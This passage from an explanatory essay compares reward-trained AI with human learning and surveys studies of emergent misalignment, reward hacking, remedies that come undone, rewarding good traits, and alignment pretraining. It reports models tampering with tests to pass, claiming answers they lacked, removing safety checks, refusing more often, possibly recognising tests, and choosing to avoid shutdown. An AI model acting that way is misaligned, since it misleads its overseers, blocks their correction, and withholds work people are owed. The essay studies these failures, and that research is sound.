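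This was an easy test of persistence, though. The old goal was absent in the second stage, so the agents lost nothing by pursuing it. Byrnes's claim is about a desire that keeps producing unrewarded actions, like Nora's phone calls to Tom, and this experiment doesn't reproduce that situation. It also used only one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one training run for each sequence of goals.

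### Rewarding progress instead of success

In the maze, the reward function was correct, but the agents learned something slightly different. In most real tasks, people supply the reward function, and they tend to reward progress as well as success. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that rewarding progress even slightly can ruin an agent's behaviour.

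Their formal example has three states, which we can picture as stages in a student's life. On an ordinary day she gains nothing, and there's a 1% chance that she can start revising for an exam the next day. Revising is unpleasant, so she loses 1 point for each day of it. After a day of revision, she can take the exam, which she always passes, earning 100 points and returning to ordinary life. Or she can skip the exam and keep revising.

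Suppose an AI tutor controls a student's timetable and should maximise her average daily reward. If she takes every exam, each cycle lasts 102 days on average (100 ordinary days, one of revision and one for the exam) and earns her 99 points, or about 0.97 a day. If she revises for ever, she gets −1 a day, the worst possible result.

Revision has a low reward but a high value, because a student who is revising has an exam just ahead of her instead of a hundred days away. That puts her about 97 points ahead of a student on an ordinary day. Now suppose the tutor's reward function mixes the two up slightly, so that it is 95% her true reward and 5% value:

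| | Ordinary day | Revision | Exam | Average per day if she takes exams | Average per day if she revises for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 | 0.97 | −1 |
| Value, compared with an ordinary day | 0 | 97 | 99 | | |
| Tutor's reward function | 0 | 3.9 | 100 | 1.02 | 3.9 |

The tutor now earns nearly four times as much reward by keeping her revising forever. With these numbers, any share of value above about 2% has the same effect. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share, however small, the agent will choose the worst possible policy if the final reward is large enough and chances to earn it are rare enough.

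This mixture can arise even when everyone is careful. Agents are commonly trained by asking people which of two short clips they prefer, then fitting a reward function to their choices. The method assumes that people pick the clip with more reward in it. But a person who watches a student open her textbook also thinks about the exam. If people compare single steps and judge them by where they lead, the fitted reward function measures only value.

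Something similar happened when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents in 2018 to play Atari games using reward functions learned from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player uses a ladder on the way to a key, the agent went to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues point out that this was hardly a catastrophe. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they think their definition of the mixture is probably too strict to fit real reward functions exactly.

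People also turn means into ends. Some keep saving money long after they have any use for it. But few students revise for ever, because revision stays unpleasant however much they expect from the exam, so their inborn reward function keeps correcting them. The tutor's reward function itself contains the error, so the tutor is rewarded every day it repeats the mistake. Turning means into ends is therefore safer in learners like people, whose own rewards still reflect the downsides, and an agent that learns its reward function from people's choices may lack that protection.

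### How far does learned cheating spread?

Language models provide evidence about behaviour that people would judge morally. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They trained the model on worked examples, so the result isn't direct evidence about training by reward.

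Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then produced the same effect with RL (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with graders that rewarded insecure code or wrong answers about health, law or car maintenance. Training in many of these areas made the model broadly misaligned, meaning here that it expressed a wish to harm or control people, or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. The effect was stronger in a version of the model that hadn't had safety training.

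Models also learn to cheat in less artificial settings, where no one intends it. Wang and colleagues examined a model from the o3-mini family that had trained on programming tasks with a grader that did not detect when the model tampered with the tests that checked its code. By the end of training, the model tried to cheat about 80% of the time. With a stricter grader, the same model almost never tried to cheat.

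The cheating model scored 0% for misalignment on the main test, 44 prompts designed to bring out malicious or unethical answers. On more specific tests, it was more likely than the honest version to claim it had an answer when it lacked the tools to find one, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. It was no more likely to make things up when asked about facts it couldn't have known. So learned cheating spread to other kinds of dishonesty and corner-cutting, but didn't make the model broadly malicious. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models.

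Most parents would recognize that pattern. A child who gets away with copying homework may start to lie about having done it, without becoming cruel. Shard theory predicts something similar, because reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to the cheating, and some of those thoughts could be useful for other kinds of cheating.

The broader kind of misalignment looks much less human. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a model that had been trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly. People who give bad advice about cars aren't known to recommend robbery as a result. It's hard to see how anyone could have predicted the model's behavior from watching people learn.

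Wang and colleagues trace the misalignment to pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find features that had become more active in the misaligned models. The most influential one was normally active on the words of morally dubious characters. Artificially increasing this feature made an ordinary model give misaligned answers, and reducing it in misaligned models made them less misaligned. The researchers did this work on models that had learned from worked examples, but the RL models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

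On this explanation, a model trained on a lot of human text can already imitate many kinds of character, some of them nasty. Bad advice is more likely from a nasty character than from a helpful assistant, so rewarding bad advice makes the model more like that character in other ways too. This also explains how a reward can change so much with so little information, because it only has to select a character that the model already learned from text.

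### Do the remedies last?

The stricter grader prevented the cheating, but developers won't always notice a weak grader in time. Wang and colleagues therefore tried to repair a misaligned model. They took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and trained it on good code. About 120 examples brought its misalignment down to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead, which had nothing to do with code, brought misalignment down to 0.5%. They didn't try this repair on the models they had trained by reward.

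Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such repairs can be less complete than they appear. They tested three remedies:

- mixing the bad examples with good ones;
- training on good examples afterwards;
- stating during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case, so that the model has less reason to behave badly elsewhere.

All three could remove misalignment on standard tests, but some of it returned when the researchers made the test questions look more like the original bad examples. In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions, but 22% of the time when the instructions resembled a coding task. In another experiment, misalignment still returned with coding cues after 10,000 good examples.

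The third remedy worked better when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning, though some misalignment remained. Dubiński and colleagues used worked examples throughout, so we don't know how far their results apply to RL. They still consider the remedies potentially useful because they often reduced misaligned answers even when the cues were present.

Shard theory would predict this dependence on context. If training produces motives that become active in particular situations, new training in other situations may leave the old motives unchanged. Similarly, a man who is patient with his children may be a bully at work, and someone who met him only at home would misjudge him. An employer can guess that the workplace is worth checking, but a language model's behavior can depend on something as trivial as the format of the answer, so a developer may not know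 which situations to test.

### Rewarding good conduct

Reward can also spread good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, report the most encouraging experiment so far in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They described fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate realistic conversations in which each trait would be difficult to show, each conversation with its own criteria for a good response. One model spent 5% of its RL training on these conversations and the rest on the usual tasks. A comparison model used the same amount of computing on the usual tasks alone.

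The researchers then gave both models 53 tests of safety, honesty and helpfulness that others had designed for other purposes. The model with the extra training did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on 3.

Two further experiments indicate that this improvement came from what the researchers rewarded, not from the subject matter of the conversations. In one, all the extra conversations were about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect. In the other, the researchers kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the fifteen traits. This model did not improve significantly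 on any of ten representative tests, while the original version had improved significantly on seven.

The model may have scored better partly because it learned to avoid answering. It declined to answer 24% of the time on the alignment tests, compared with 13% for the comparison model, and refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusals can't explain all of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered.

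The model may also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this with 16 tests built from real users' conversations. The model did better on 14, but only by 3.6 points on average. The smaller gain might mean that part of the improvement depends on recognising a test, or that ordinary conversations leave less room to improve. The researchers don't claim to have ruled out test recognition.

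The researchers also tried to undo the good behaviour by training the model to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, while the score of a model that had not yet been through RL fell by 0.36. This comparison can't show that rewarding good traits caused the smaller drop, because any large amount of RL might have had the same effect.

This is good evidence for the weaker alignment claim, that some reward function and some course of training can move an agent towards good conduct in situations it hasn't trained on. It is weaker evidence that crude rewards are enough. OpenAI's researchers supplied separate criteria for each conversation, whereas a smile is the same signal whatever Nora has just done to produce it. Their method is more like a parent praising a child from a written list than like the inborn circuits in shard theory. An agent that scores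 0.40 on a test of honest programming is also far from reliable.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested models that companies had already released. The scores of OpenAI's models on seven traits rose steadily from o3 to GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but recent models were still relatively weak at accepting correction and at being open about their reasoning. People aren't good at accepting correction of their values either, as Carlsmith pointed out, so a developer would want an agent to be less like a person in that respect.

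### What human text contributes

All the language models in these experiments learned from enormous amounts of human writing before they were trained by reward, so it is hard to say what their behaviour shows about learning by reward. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much the text alone matters by training several fairly small language models from scratch and varying only what the text said about AI. For some models, about 1% of the text was invented news articles, stories and other documents in which AI systems behaved either well or badly.

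They then asked each model to choose between two actions as an AI assistant. One action was always tempting but misaligned, such as avoiding being shut down:

| What the model had trained on | Misaligned choices, topics covered by the invented documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
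| Ordinary text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training on stories of well-behaved AI cut misaligned choices by about four-fifths or more, without any reward. The difference persisted after further training on good conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on stories of badly behaved AI ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one after this further training.

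Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and a model can pick the right answer because the documents have taught it what a good AI would say. Still, the result shows that a language model can start reward training with strong tendencies in either direction. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) suggests that those tendencies affect the results of later training. The researchers could use a model's internal activity before narrow training to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards, even when the model had only been pretrained.

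Pretraining therefore confounds the comparison with people, whether a model behaves well or badly. A language model that behaves well may be imitating the decent people in its training text, and reward may have done little more than bring that behaviour out. Byrnes gives this explanation for why language models haven't shown the indifference to people that he predicts for powerful RL agents. A model that behaves badly may likewise be imitating a villain from a novel, which wouldn't show that reward makes agents callous.

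Children don't start from nothing. They have inherited brains and grow up among people who tell them stories, so a pretrained model may resemble a child more closely than an agent that begins with random movements does. This is a reasonable defense of the human analogy, but it means no longer crediting trial and error with the result. Children are also born with rewards that, if Byrnes is right, make other people's feelings matter to them before they know any stories about kindness, whereas pretraining gives a model only the stories.

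The maze agents had no text to imitate, so imitation can't explain their behavior, but they also had nobody to care about. Researchers could separate the effects of text and reward by taking models like those of Tice and colleagues, which differ only in the text they started from, and giving them all the same RL training. If the models ended up behaving alike, reward would be mostly responsible for their behavior. Tice and colleagues' own later training used examples and preferences, so it doesn't separate the two effects.
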